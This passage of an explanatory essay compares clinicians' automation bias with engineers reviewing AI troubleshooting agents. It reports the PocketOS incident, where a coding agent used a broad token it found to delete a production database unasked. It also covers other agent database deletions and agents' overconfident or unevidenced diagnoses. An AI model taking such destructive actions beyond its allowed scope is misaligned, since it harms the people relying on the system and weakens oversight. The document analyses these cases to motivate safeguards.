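After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 and 18 percentage points. But these averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, doctors made the correct first choice in about 62 per cent of the cases with flawed advice, or 54 per cent using the adjusted gap. The flawed advice lowered accuracy a lot, but doctors still got most of those cases right. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted the AI. The others can't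 have been misled by it, so the effect on those who did read the advice was probably larger.

Every group took the course and worked with AI, so the trial can't show whether either helped. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a companion trial with 60 doctors, those with AI scored 71.4 per cent and those without it scored 42.6 per cent. We can't compare these scores directly with the 73.3 per cent because the cases may have differed in difficulty. But doctors with partly flawed advice may still do better than doctors with none.

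Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

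Doctors may trust AI advice no more than human advice. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports an experiment in which hospital doctors followed advice at nearly the same rate whether they thought it came from an AI or a human specialist. The pathologists who moved towards a colleague's earlier diagnosis were following a human. Labelling a diagnosis "AI-generated" therefore seems unlikely to make a reviewer much more careful.

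### Explanations that didn't help

A reviewer who can see why an AI reached its conclusion might notice when the reasoning is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 US clinicians and an AI model that interpreted chest X-rays. The clinicians had to judge whether each patient's severe breathing problems were caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination of these.

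The researchers deliberately biased some of the model's predictions. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one version that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction. For the biased model, the heatmap might highlight thin bones, a sign of age rather than pneumonia.

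Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73 per cent. It changed as follows:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmap recovered only about two of the 11 points, and that could be chance. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the problem, because the heatmaps pointed to areas unrelated to the disease. The clinicians' extra errors were mostly diagnoses of diseases the patients didn't have.

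A heatmap shows where a model looked but not why that area matters. Language models can give reasons and cite sources, so their explanations might be easier to check. Results from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggest that citations also make wrong answers more persuasive. In that study, 46 doctors answered questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with it. They also judged whether the sources it cited supported its answer:

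| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the model's was wrong | 92% | 35% |

The researchers didn't assign supporting sources at random, so wrong answers that come with a convincing source may simply be harder to recognise. But these doctors had looked at the sources and decided they supported the answer, so reading a citation is not enough to catch an error. A source can be accurate about a disease that the patient doesn't have. Similarly, a troubleshooting agent could correctly explain how connection leaks work when a slow database caused the failure.

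### Warning lights and withheld predictions

Qazi's team later tried to help doctors recognize which AI suggestions to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the suggestions again contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each suggestion. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

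This is a promising result for a simple remedy, but the study may overstate the benefit because its errors were planted. The other models were unlikely to repeat a mistake that a researcher had written into the advice. Models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, so they might well repeat a mistake that ChatGPT had made by itself. The light would then be green, giving the doctor an extra reason to believe the error.

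Another option is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of breathing problems. In cases the model got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent when they saw its predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the loss.

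However, clinicians then failed to treat diseases more often than they did with no AI. They had confirmed beforehand that the message didn't mean the disease was absent, but some may have taken it that way. An engineer could similarly assume the cache is fine if an agent reports on the database and the network but leaves out the cache because the agent is unsure about it. The agent should state that it hasn't ruled out the cache, and give the engineer a way to check.

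The experiment also gave this method an advantage a real system wouldn't have, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid a few accurate predictions as well to make the test more realistic.

### When a reviewer makes the answer worse

Doctors also reject good advice. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, most of them French kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. Those without AI had the correct diagnosis in their top three 37.2 per cent of the time. The others gave their own diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise their answers. Their final answers included the correct diagnosis 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone.

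Doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 answers in which they were initially wrong and GPT-5 was right. Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so this rate may understate how often wrong suggestions mislead doctors. Still, ignoring good advice clearly led to more wrong answers in this trial than following bad advice did.

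Radiologists have shown a similar tendency to give AI output too little weight. In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one measure the AI outperformed 78 per cent of them, but because of this tendency, its help didn't improve their average accuracy.

A short calculation shows when review helps. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right. The reviewer replaces a share c of its wrong diagnoses with the right one, and a share r of its right diagnoses with a wrong one. Then:

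final accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × c

Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time (a = 0.9), and the reviewer fixes half of its errors (c = 0.5) but wrongly overrules a tenth of its correct answers (r = 0.1). The final accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, lower than the AI's 0.9 without a reviewer. Review improves accuracy only when c / r is greater than a / (1 − a). If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong diagnosis as to overrule a right one. If the AI is right half the time, the ratio only has to exceed one.

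In the formula, the reviewer must either accept the AI's diagnosis or replace it. The doctors in these trials worked from written cases and couldn't order another test. An engineer who doubts an agent's diagnosis can often run a query that distinguishes it from the alternatives, so doubting a correct diagnosis may delay the engineer by only a few minutes. The engineer can also find out that the agent's diagnosis is wrong without having a better one.

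### Who should give an opinion first

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using a customised version of GPT-4 in a trial of 70 US doctors. One group pasted a written case into the system and saw its analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, and then pasted in the case with their answers.

The system had instructions to analyse the case independently and rank five possible diagnoses. It would then compare its list with the doctor's, set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticise both sets of reasoning and invite the doctor to discuss them. This lets a doctor see which diagnosis is missing from one list and which finding might settle the disagreement. Doctors who gave their opinion first got the comparison automatically, and the rest could ask for it.

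| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90 per cent for the AI alone.) The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

This result doesn't show that seeing the AI's answer first is safer. Nobody planted errors in this trial, and the AI was usually right, so a doctor who accepted all its answers without thinking would have scored well. To find out which order helps doctors catch more errors, researchers would need to give flawed advice like Qazi's to two groups like Everett's.

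The 75 per cent figure also comes from the first answers of the doctors who later consulted the AI, so part of their improvement may come from having a second try at the same case. After seeing the AI's analysis, doctors did better on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and worse in 12.

The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues compared 29 conversations from each group. When the system had seen the doctor's answers, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases. When it hadn't, its list contained all three of another doctor's diagnoses in only 3 per cent. It had been instructed to do its own analysis before considering the doctor's, but the doctor's answers apparently still affected that analysis. Any agreement the doctor then saw would partly reflect their own opinion. It is more reliable to run the AI's analysis in a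 separate session, as Volvo does with most of its analysts, and show each side the other's answer only when both have finished.

Evidence is mixed on whether making their own diagnosis first protects doctors from a wrong AI diagnosis. In the kidney trial, doctors always answered first and gave up few correct answers after seeing the AI's. But Bihorac describes an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues in which 48 doctors listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgement first didn't improve their overall accuracy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed over to the other.

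An independent first opinion also leaves a record of what the doctor thought before the AI could influence them, a benefit these scores don't measure. A hospital can use those records to count how often the AI corrects its doctors and how often it misleads them.

### In a working clinic

Most of this evidence comes from written cases, without the interruptions of a real clinic. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which only 19 of the studies using real-world data were randomised trials.

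*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports one trial with real patients. The researchers worried that specialists would copy the chatbot's assessments, so they compared the notes of doctors who had its help with those of doctors who didn't. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment.

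The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's output. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a comparison of whole groups could easily miss a few patients whose doctor accepted a wrong suggestion, and the researchers didn't plant errors to see how doctors would respond. Copying would also be hard to detect if the chatbot's assessments were mostly what the doctors would have written anyway.

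### Technicians who only took readings

The same problem appeared in technical work long before language models. In *Human interaction with an "intelligent" machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) observed technicians using an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists, to diagnose faults in an electromechanical device. Its designers had expected technicians mainly to take the measurements it requested and enter the results.

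This worked badly whenever something unexpected happened, such as an ambiguous instruction, a wrong reading entered by a technician, or a fault the program didn't cover. Success then depended on technicians who understood the device, could work out what the program was checking, and noticed when its diagnosis was going wrong. Roth and her co-authors argued that the program should help a person solve the problem, instead of using the person to fill gaps in its data.

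An engineer who approves an agent's diagnosis may have even less direct contact with the problem than the technicians, who handled the device and saw each reading. A modern agent collects its own telemetry and may give the engineer only a conclusion. An engineer who has never seen the system fail has little to compare that conclusion with. That is why Palcuie expects a new colleague to be persuaded immediately when Claude blames a lost cache on a shortage of servers.

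But new staff don't always do worse with an AI. Palcuie also describes investigating a series of crashes by reading the logs himself. A teammate who had joined two or three months earlier gave the logs to Claude, which found the file, the line of code and the error message before Palcuie had finished two pages. Anyone can open that file and see whether the line could produce that message, but an engineer can reject the capacity explanation only by knowing that a lost cache produces the same graph. A new engineer can therefore safely review some diagnoses but not others, and can't tell which from the agent's confidence.

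### Losing the practice that review depends on

Palcuie worries that if agents handle the routine failures, experienced engineers will lose their skills and junior ones will miss the easy incidents that used to train them. Both would then be less prepared for a major failure that the model can't solve. He also thinks engineers may put less effort into preventing failures if failures no longer wake them up.

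He offers this as a concern, not a finding. Medical teachers have similar concerns, and *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes many of the warnings to opinion pieces and surveys. An experiment with Chinese medical students, which Bihorac describes, provides more direct evidence about learning. Fan and colleagues gave some students an AI that answered questions on request and others an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week after losing access, the students diagnosed one difficult case:

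| Help during practice | Correct diagnosis a week later |
|---|---|
| AI that asked for their reasoning | 24.6% |
| AI that gave answers | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

The experiment suggests that AI answers teach less than questions do. It doesn't show that they damage skill, since students who got answers did no worse than those who had practised alone. It used only one test case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students. The students were also beginners, and an experienced engineer who stops practising may be affected differently.

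Reviewing also gives people little practice at catching errors when the AI is usually right. If an agent is wrong in one incident out of 20 and an engineer reviews two incidents a week, the engineer will see a wrong diagnosis about once every ten weeks, and may not find out that it was wrong. Doctors in Qazi's trial faced errors in half their cases, which gave them far more chances to become suspicious. Teams could give engineers more practice by regularly having them diagnose an old failure, either without the agent or with a wrong diagnosis attached.

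### What to give the reviewer

A reviewer who sees only the agent's explanation can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is true. The advice about ALS was consistent, but a doctor could catch the error by going back to the case and looking for the muscle recording, or by asking how ALS would explain the antibodies. The shop's engineer needs the raw evidence, which would be the list of 50 connections with the state of each one, rather than the agent's statement that most are idle. The engineer also needs access to measurements the agent didn't cite, because they may contain evidence against the diagnosis.

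Reviewers who have too little time to check an AI's advice can go further wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated what share of the cells in tissue samples were cancerous, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. After seeing the AI's advice, they abandoned a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25 per cent in 38 of 560 assessments, and corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, it seemed to make their estimates less accurate. The researchers had too little usable data for a firm statistical test of the effect on accuracy.

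Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with an AI without being punished. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who go against an AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to accept a doubtful diagnosis. An engineer could feel similar pressure if a manager asks why they delayed an AI's repair.

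The harness can have engineers form their own opinion before they see the agent's. When payments start timing out, for example, it could show the engineer the alert and the main measurements, but hide the agent's diagnosis until the engineer has written down a likely cause and one observation that would count against it. This might take two minutes, which is reasonable for most failures but perhaps not when the shop is losing every sale. If the engineer suspects a slow database and the agent suspects a leak, they can look at the open connections together before anyone changes the payment program.

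## A production database deleted to clear a credential error

The online shop's agent has to ask an engineer before it changes anything. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted a volume, the virtual disk that holds a program's data, without being asked to. It was trying to fix a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key wasn't the one another program expected. The volume held the production database, the live one that PocketOS's customers relied on.

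### Nine seconds and two days

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. PocketOS kept its data with a hosting company called Railway, and the agent needed a token, a kind of password for programs, to give Railway instructions. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one delete command, which took nine seconds.

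The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway employee Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. The disruption to PocketOS lasted about two days, and for more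 than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

### The assumption and the permissions

The agent's command made sense only if deleting the volume would clear the credential error and the volume belonged only to staging. The first assumption may have had some basis, because some databases set their password only when they start with an empty disk, so developers sometimes wipe a test database to reset the password. The second assumption was false, and the agent apparently never checked it.

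The agent's false assumption did damage only because the token worked on production as well as staging and Railway carried out the deletion immediately. Someone who deleted the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. If the agent had been right about the volume, the token's permissions would have done no harm, and PocketOS might not have discovered how broad they were.

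Crane complained that every Railway token could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one project or even one environment, but admitted that the website didn't make this option obvious. Those limits control where a token works, but Crane also wanted limits on what it could do there. A token for managing production's web domains might still have been able to delete production's data. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reports that Crane accepted some blame, telling a critic that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer".

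Railway already knew about the danger. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and an employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

Agents have made similar mistakes before. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, whose new laptop had a small set-up error. Claude Code was supposed to clean up duplicates but erased his live website and years of course data, which Amazon's support staff helped him restore. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July 2026 the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, only part of which was saved by backups.

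### The "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether other environments used the volume, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane called this a confession, and several news reports repeated it.

The model's apologetic list of broken rules is weaker evidence of why it ran the delete command than it may appear. A language model writes each reply from the preceding text, which by then included the command, the project's rules and a question from a man who had just lost his database. An apology like this is a likely reply to that text, whatever had produced the command. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that a model rating its own certainty is generating more text, based on how people express confidence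 rather than on how often they are right.

A log of the session would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it, so those parts of the reply can be checked. But a log can't confirm that the agent "guessed". Anything the agent wrote before the command would be better evidence, but Crane's post quotes none of it. The agent may have taken the volume for a staging one, which is plausible given its task, or it may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to. In either case, looking up which programs used the volume would have exposed the error.

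The reply also quotes a rule against destructive git commands. Git is a program that stores versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule may not have covered this case. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems it acts on have to enforce the limits.

### How sure is sure enough

An agent has to decide how confident it should be before it deletes something. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives doctors a formula for this kind of decision, in which they choose between withholding treatment, testing further and treating at once.

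The simplest version leaves out the test. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. B is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. The expected gain from treating is then:

p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is positive when p is greater than H / (B + H), the action threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very likely, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

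The same formula works for repairs, with minutes of outage in place of health. The numbers here are invented. Rolling back the shop's new version saves 60 minutes if that version caused the failure and wastes 5 if it didn't, so the threshold is 5 / 65, or about 8 per cent. Deleting a volume also saves 60 minutes if the agent is right, but if it is wrong, the outage lasts 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours, so the threshold is 1,800 / 1,860, or about 97 per cent.

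At PocketOS, the benefit was probably much smaller than 60 minutes, because an error in staging doesn't affect customers. If waiting for Crane would have delayed the work by only ten minutes, the threshold would be 99.4 per cent.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) note in *The threshold model revisited* that doctors haven't used the formula widely, partly because its thresholds often look implausible next to what doctors do. People also weigh harms differently, so a patient who particularly fears a drug's side effects should have a higher threshold for taking it. In software, minutes of outage are a poor measure of the harm of losing data permanently.

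### A two-minute check

Suppose an agent is 90 per cent likely to be right that deleting a volume is safe and will fix the problem. It could instead run a two-minute check that always gives the correct answer.

| Choice | If the agent is right | If the agent is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | Saves 60 minutes | Loses 1,800 minutes | Loses 126 minutes |
| Check first, delete only if the check confirms it | Saves 58 minutes | Loses 2 minutes | Saves 52 minutes |
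| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting at once is worse than doing nothing, although the agent is probably right. Checking first is much better than either.

Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for situations like this. Below the testing threshold, the disease is so unlikely that even a test isn't worthwhile. Above the test-treatment threshold, it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing. With the two-minute check, the shop's thresholds are:

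| Action | Do nothing below | Check first | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back the new version | 3% | 3% to 60% | 60% |
| Delete a volume | 3% | 3% to 99.9% | 99.9% |

An engineer who is 70 per cent sure that the new version is at fault should therefore roll it back without a two-minute check. But almost no realistic level of confidence justifies skipping the check before the deletion.

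The check has to be accurate, however. Checking first still saves 43 minutes on average if the check wrongly clears one production volume in 20, but if it wrongly clears half of them, deleting whatever passes loses 38 minutes on average. A volume that passes this weaker check is only about 95 per cent likely to be safe, which is below the 97 per cent threshold. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medical tests, which are only useful if the result is likely to influence what the doctor does.

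### Why a model's confidence isn't a probability

The harness could ask the agent how sure it is and compare the answer to the threshold. This works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence.

In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two open models the records of 660 hospital patients and asked how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an irregular heart rhythm or heart failure. Given one patient with a disease and one without, the models rated the sick patient higher about 51 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

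The stated probabilities were also badly calibrated. For heart failure, Llama 3's were off by 77 percentage points on average, but the error fell to one point when the researchers added each patient's sex to the description. A low error doesn't make the probabilities useful, though. Since 11 per cent of the patients had heart failure, a model that gave every patient an 11 per cent probability would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing whom to treat.

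Newer models' stated confidence matches their accuracy much better, at least on exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, confidence differed from accuracy by about six points on average. Across all six models, the gap ranged from 4 points for questions about skin to 14 for social and preventive medicine, so a low average can include subjects with much larger errors.

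If an agent reports 97 per cent confidence but is right 91 per cent of the time, the six-point error matters a lot for a deletion, because deleting at once loses 107 minutes on average. The same error hardly matters for a rollback with a threshold of 8 per cent.

Coding agents, whose work is closer to repairing a system, have been far too confident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. Another copy of each model then reviewed each solution without running any tests and estimated the chance that it worked.

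| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs first made the estimates more realistic. In one task, a program for a library website was leaving out a book identifier. The ordinary reviewer thought the one-line change was sensible and gave it an 85 per cent chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25 per cent after noticing that a later step would still drop the identifier, and the change did fail. With GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, and correcting the original estimates with a formula fitted to actual results worked much better.

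A team could make such a correction itself by recording how often the agent is right when it says 90 per cent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that agents' scores can help rank cases but need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities. Keeping such a record is practical for common, minor repairs but not for deletions, because a team would need about 90 correct deletions in a row to be reasonably sure that the agent was right more than 97 per cent of the time.

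*ARGUS* (2026) describes a troubleshooting tool whose prototype reported the model's own confidence, which was badly calibrated and varied between runs of the same failure. The tool now calculates a confidence label from the share of its queries that succeeded and the number of other sources it found, such as past incidents. This label is more consistent, but it measures how thoroughly the agent investigated, so an agent whose queries all succeeded could still blame the wrong cause.

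### Acting before the cause is known

Waiting for a diagnosis is sometimes riskier than acting without one. A doctor gives oxygen to a patient who is struggling to breathe before finding out whether the cause is pneumonia or a clot, because oxygen helps in both cases. The decision then depends on the chance that the action will help, which can be high even when each possible diagnosis is uncertain.

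Rolling back a recent change works in a similar way. If the shop's payments fail an hour after a release with 30 changes in it, engineers can roll back the release without knowing which change is to blame, as long as there's a reasonable chance that one of them is. A rollback can cause problems, though. For example, if the new version has already converted the shop's orders to a new format, the old version may be unable to read them.

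Doctors also use treatment to help find the cause. In places with few good tests for tuberculosis, they may give a patient with a cough a course of ordinary antibiotics, which have almost no effect on tuberculosis. If the patient gets better, they conclude that the cough had another cause. *Sensitivity and specificity of using trial-of-antibiotics versus sputum mycobacteriology* estimates that this practice uses 26.5 million courses of antibiotics a year, and says nobody had systematically reviewed its accuracy. A patient with both tuberculosis and a bacterial infection might improve and go home with the tuberculosis untreated.

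Abdominal tuberculosis is hard to confirm, so doctors sometimes give tuberculosis drugs and make the diagnosis if the patient responds. *Diagnosis of abdominal tuberculosis* reports that 16 to 29 per cent of cases in several series were diagnosed this way. A trial of treatment is a reasonable last resort, but it shouldn't replace a test that could settle the diagnosis.

### Why recovery doesn't prove the diagnosis

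Recovery is weak evidence for a diagnosis, as the brain tumour patient's improvement on steroids showed. Suppose an engineer is 70 per cent sure that the new version caused the shop's failure. If it did, payments recover after a rollback 95 per cent of the time. If it didn't, they still recover 50 per cent of the time, because a rollback also restarts the program and some failures pass by themselves. By Bayes' rule, the engineer's confidence rises only to 82 per cent if payments recover, but falls to 19 per cent if they don't. A failed repair is therefore more informative than a successful one, and an agent should treat it as a reason to reconsider the cause, not just try the same repair again.

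It helps to decide in advance what will count as failure. *Diagnostic Uncertainty in a Patient With Late-Onset Hypogonadism-Like Symptoms* describes a case in which doctors gave testosterone to a patient whose symptoms resembled those of a deficiency. It recommends that doctors set a date for judging the response before they start treatment, and decide what they will investigate if the response is poor. Before a rollback, an agent could likewise write down that timeouts should fall below 1 per cent within ten minutes, and that it will examine the database if they don't.

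Engineers can get stronger evidence by reintroducing the suspected cause on a test copy. If payments fail again with the new version and work with the old one, coincidence is much less likely.

### What a harness may allow

Because the agent's stated confidence is unreliable, the harness should decide mainly by how much damage an action could do and whether someone can undo it. For the online shop, the rules might be:

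| Action | Damage if the hypothesis is wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs or list volumes | Almost none | Allow at once |
| Restart the payment program | A short interruption and lost evidence | Save the evidence, then allow |
| Roll back the latest version | A few minutes, if the old version can read current data | Confirm that it can, then allow |
| Change a database setting | Other programs may slow down or fail | Test on a copy first |
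| Delete a staging volume | Lost test data, or much worse if production uses it | Look up every program that uses it, then allow |
| Delete production data | Possibly permanent loss | Require a tested backup stored elsewhere, a delay and a person's approval |

A check raises the probability that the action is right, while a backup or a delay reduces the harm if it is wrong. If the shop could undo the deletion in ten minutes, for example, H would fall from 1,800 to 10 and the threshold from 97 to 14 per cent. Railway made this kind of change after the incident, announcing in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that customers could now reverse deletions through the programming interface for 48 hours. That would have protected PocketOS, which noticed the deletion at once, but it wouldn't protect an archive that nobody opens until the following month.

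The agent also has to propose something specific enough to assess. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) evaluates proposed causes and repairs separately. In one of its examples, customers couldn't upload files because a setting had changed in the system that distributes traffic. A model attributed the failure to an unspecified problem with a program or database, and its proposed repair was essentially to find the cause and fix it. A harness can't estimate the harm of a repair that vague, so it should send the proposal back.

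A person's approval is useful only if the person can spot a mistake, which reviewers of AI advice often fail to do. The question "Are you sure you want to delete this volume?" doesn't help them spot one. A warning that the live booking system was using the volume would probably have stopped anyone at PocketOS from approving the deletion. The harness should look up that fact instead of relying on the agent's description. Crane also wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent to someone's phone.

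Rules in the harness cover only the actions that pass through it. PocketOS's agent bypassed the safeguards on Railway's website by using a token it had found on the computer. When Prisma's database software detects an agent, it blocks the most destructive commands until a person consents, but the agent could send the same commands through another program. The shop should therefore keep production tokens where the agent can't read them, and give the agent a token that works only in staging. A mistaken attempt to delete production data would then fail with an error, and the agent would have to ask for help.

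## Correct diagnoses that were never checked against the evidence

An agent can name the right cause without collecting the evidence that would confirm it. If the repair works, people may not notice that the agent skipped this step, and the same shortcut could produce a wrong diagnosis next time. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores how an agent investigated a failure as well as what it concluded.

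### Scoring the investigation

The researchers broke two demonstration applications, Online Boutique and the ticket-booking system TrainTicket, in 57 ways. Both ran on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. For each of 754 failures, the researchers ran the diagnostic queries an agent could make and saved the results. Agents choose their own queries but receive these saved results, so they all investigate the same failure.

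Annotators then listed the facts that an investigation should establish, about three per failure, and every query that would reveal each one. This allows several measures:

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | How often the agent named both the right component and the right kind of fault |
| Milestone coverage | How much of the required evidence the agent collected |
| Evidence closure | How often it collected all of that evidence |
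| Evidence order | How much it collected in a logical order |
| Evidence efficiency | What share of its queries revealed a required fact |
| Redundant actions | What share of its queries repeated an earlier one |

### The label the agent didn't look up

In one Online Boutique failure, requests could not reach the shipping service. Kubernetes finds the running copies of a program by their labels. The service's settings specified the label "shipping_service", but the running copy was labeled "shippingservice", without the underscore, so Kubernetes did not find it.

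The agent saw that the list of copies was empty and that the settings contained "shipping_service". It correctly reported a mismatch, but it never looked up the label on the running copy. It may have guessed the label from the service's name, which has no underscore.

That guess could easily have been wrong. The list is also empty when no copy is ready to take requests, such as when the program keeps crashing. If the copies had been crashing and their label did contain an underscore, changing the settings would have created the mismatch the agent thought it was fixing.

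The required evidence was the empty list (M₁) and the mismatch. The agent could establish the mismatch by finding the setting (M₂) and the label (M₃) separately, or by reading one file that showed both (M₄). Milestone coverage averages the facts that are all needed and takes the best score among alternatives:

coverage = (M₁ + max(M₄, (M₂ + M₃) / 2)) / 2 = (1 + max(0, (1 + 0) / 2)) / 2 = 0.75

The agent got full marks for its diagnosis and 0.75 for coverage, but zero for evidence closure.

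In a TrainTicket failure, another agent correctly said that a program was using the wrong port (the numbered address at which a database accepts connections). It confirmed that port 34001 refused connections, which would also have happened if the database had stopped, but it never checked which port the database was using. The database was using port 3306. In a third case, an agent correctly blamed slow responses on a delay in the code but never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

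### Luck, shortcuts and missing evidence

On Online Boutique, GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3-14B had almost opposite problems:

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, complete evidence | 35% | 33% |
| Right diagnosis, incomplete evidence | 33% | 9% |
| Wrong diagnosis, complete evidence | 4% | 22% |
| Wrong diagnosis, incomplete evidence | 28% | 36% |

GPT-5 made about half of its correct diagnoses without collecting all the required evidence. Qwen3-14B more often collected all the evidence it needed but still reached the wrong diagnosis.

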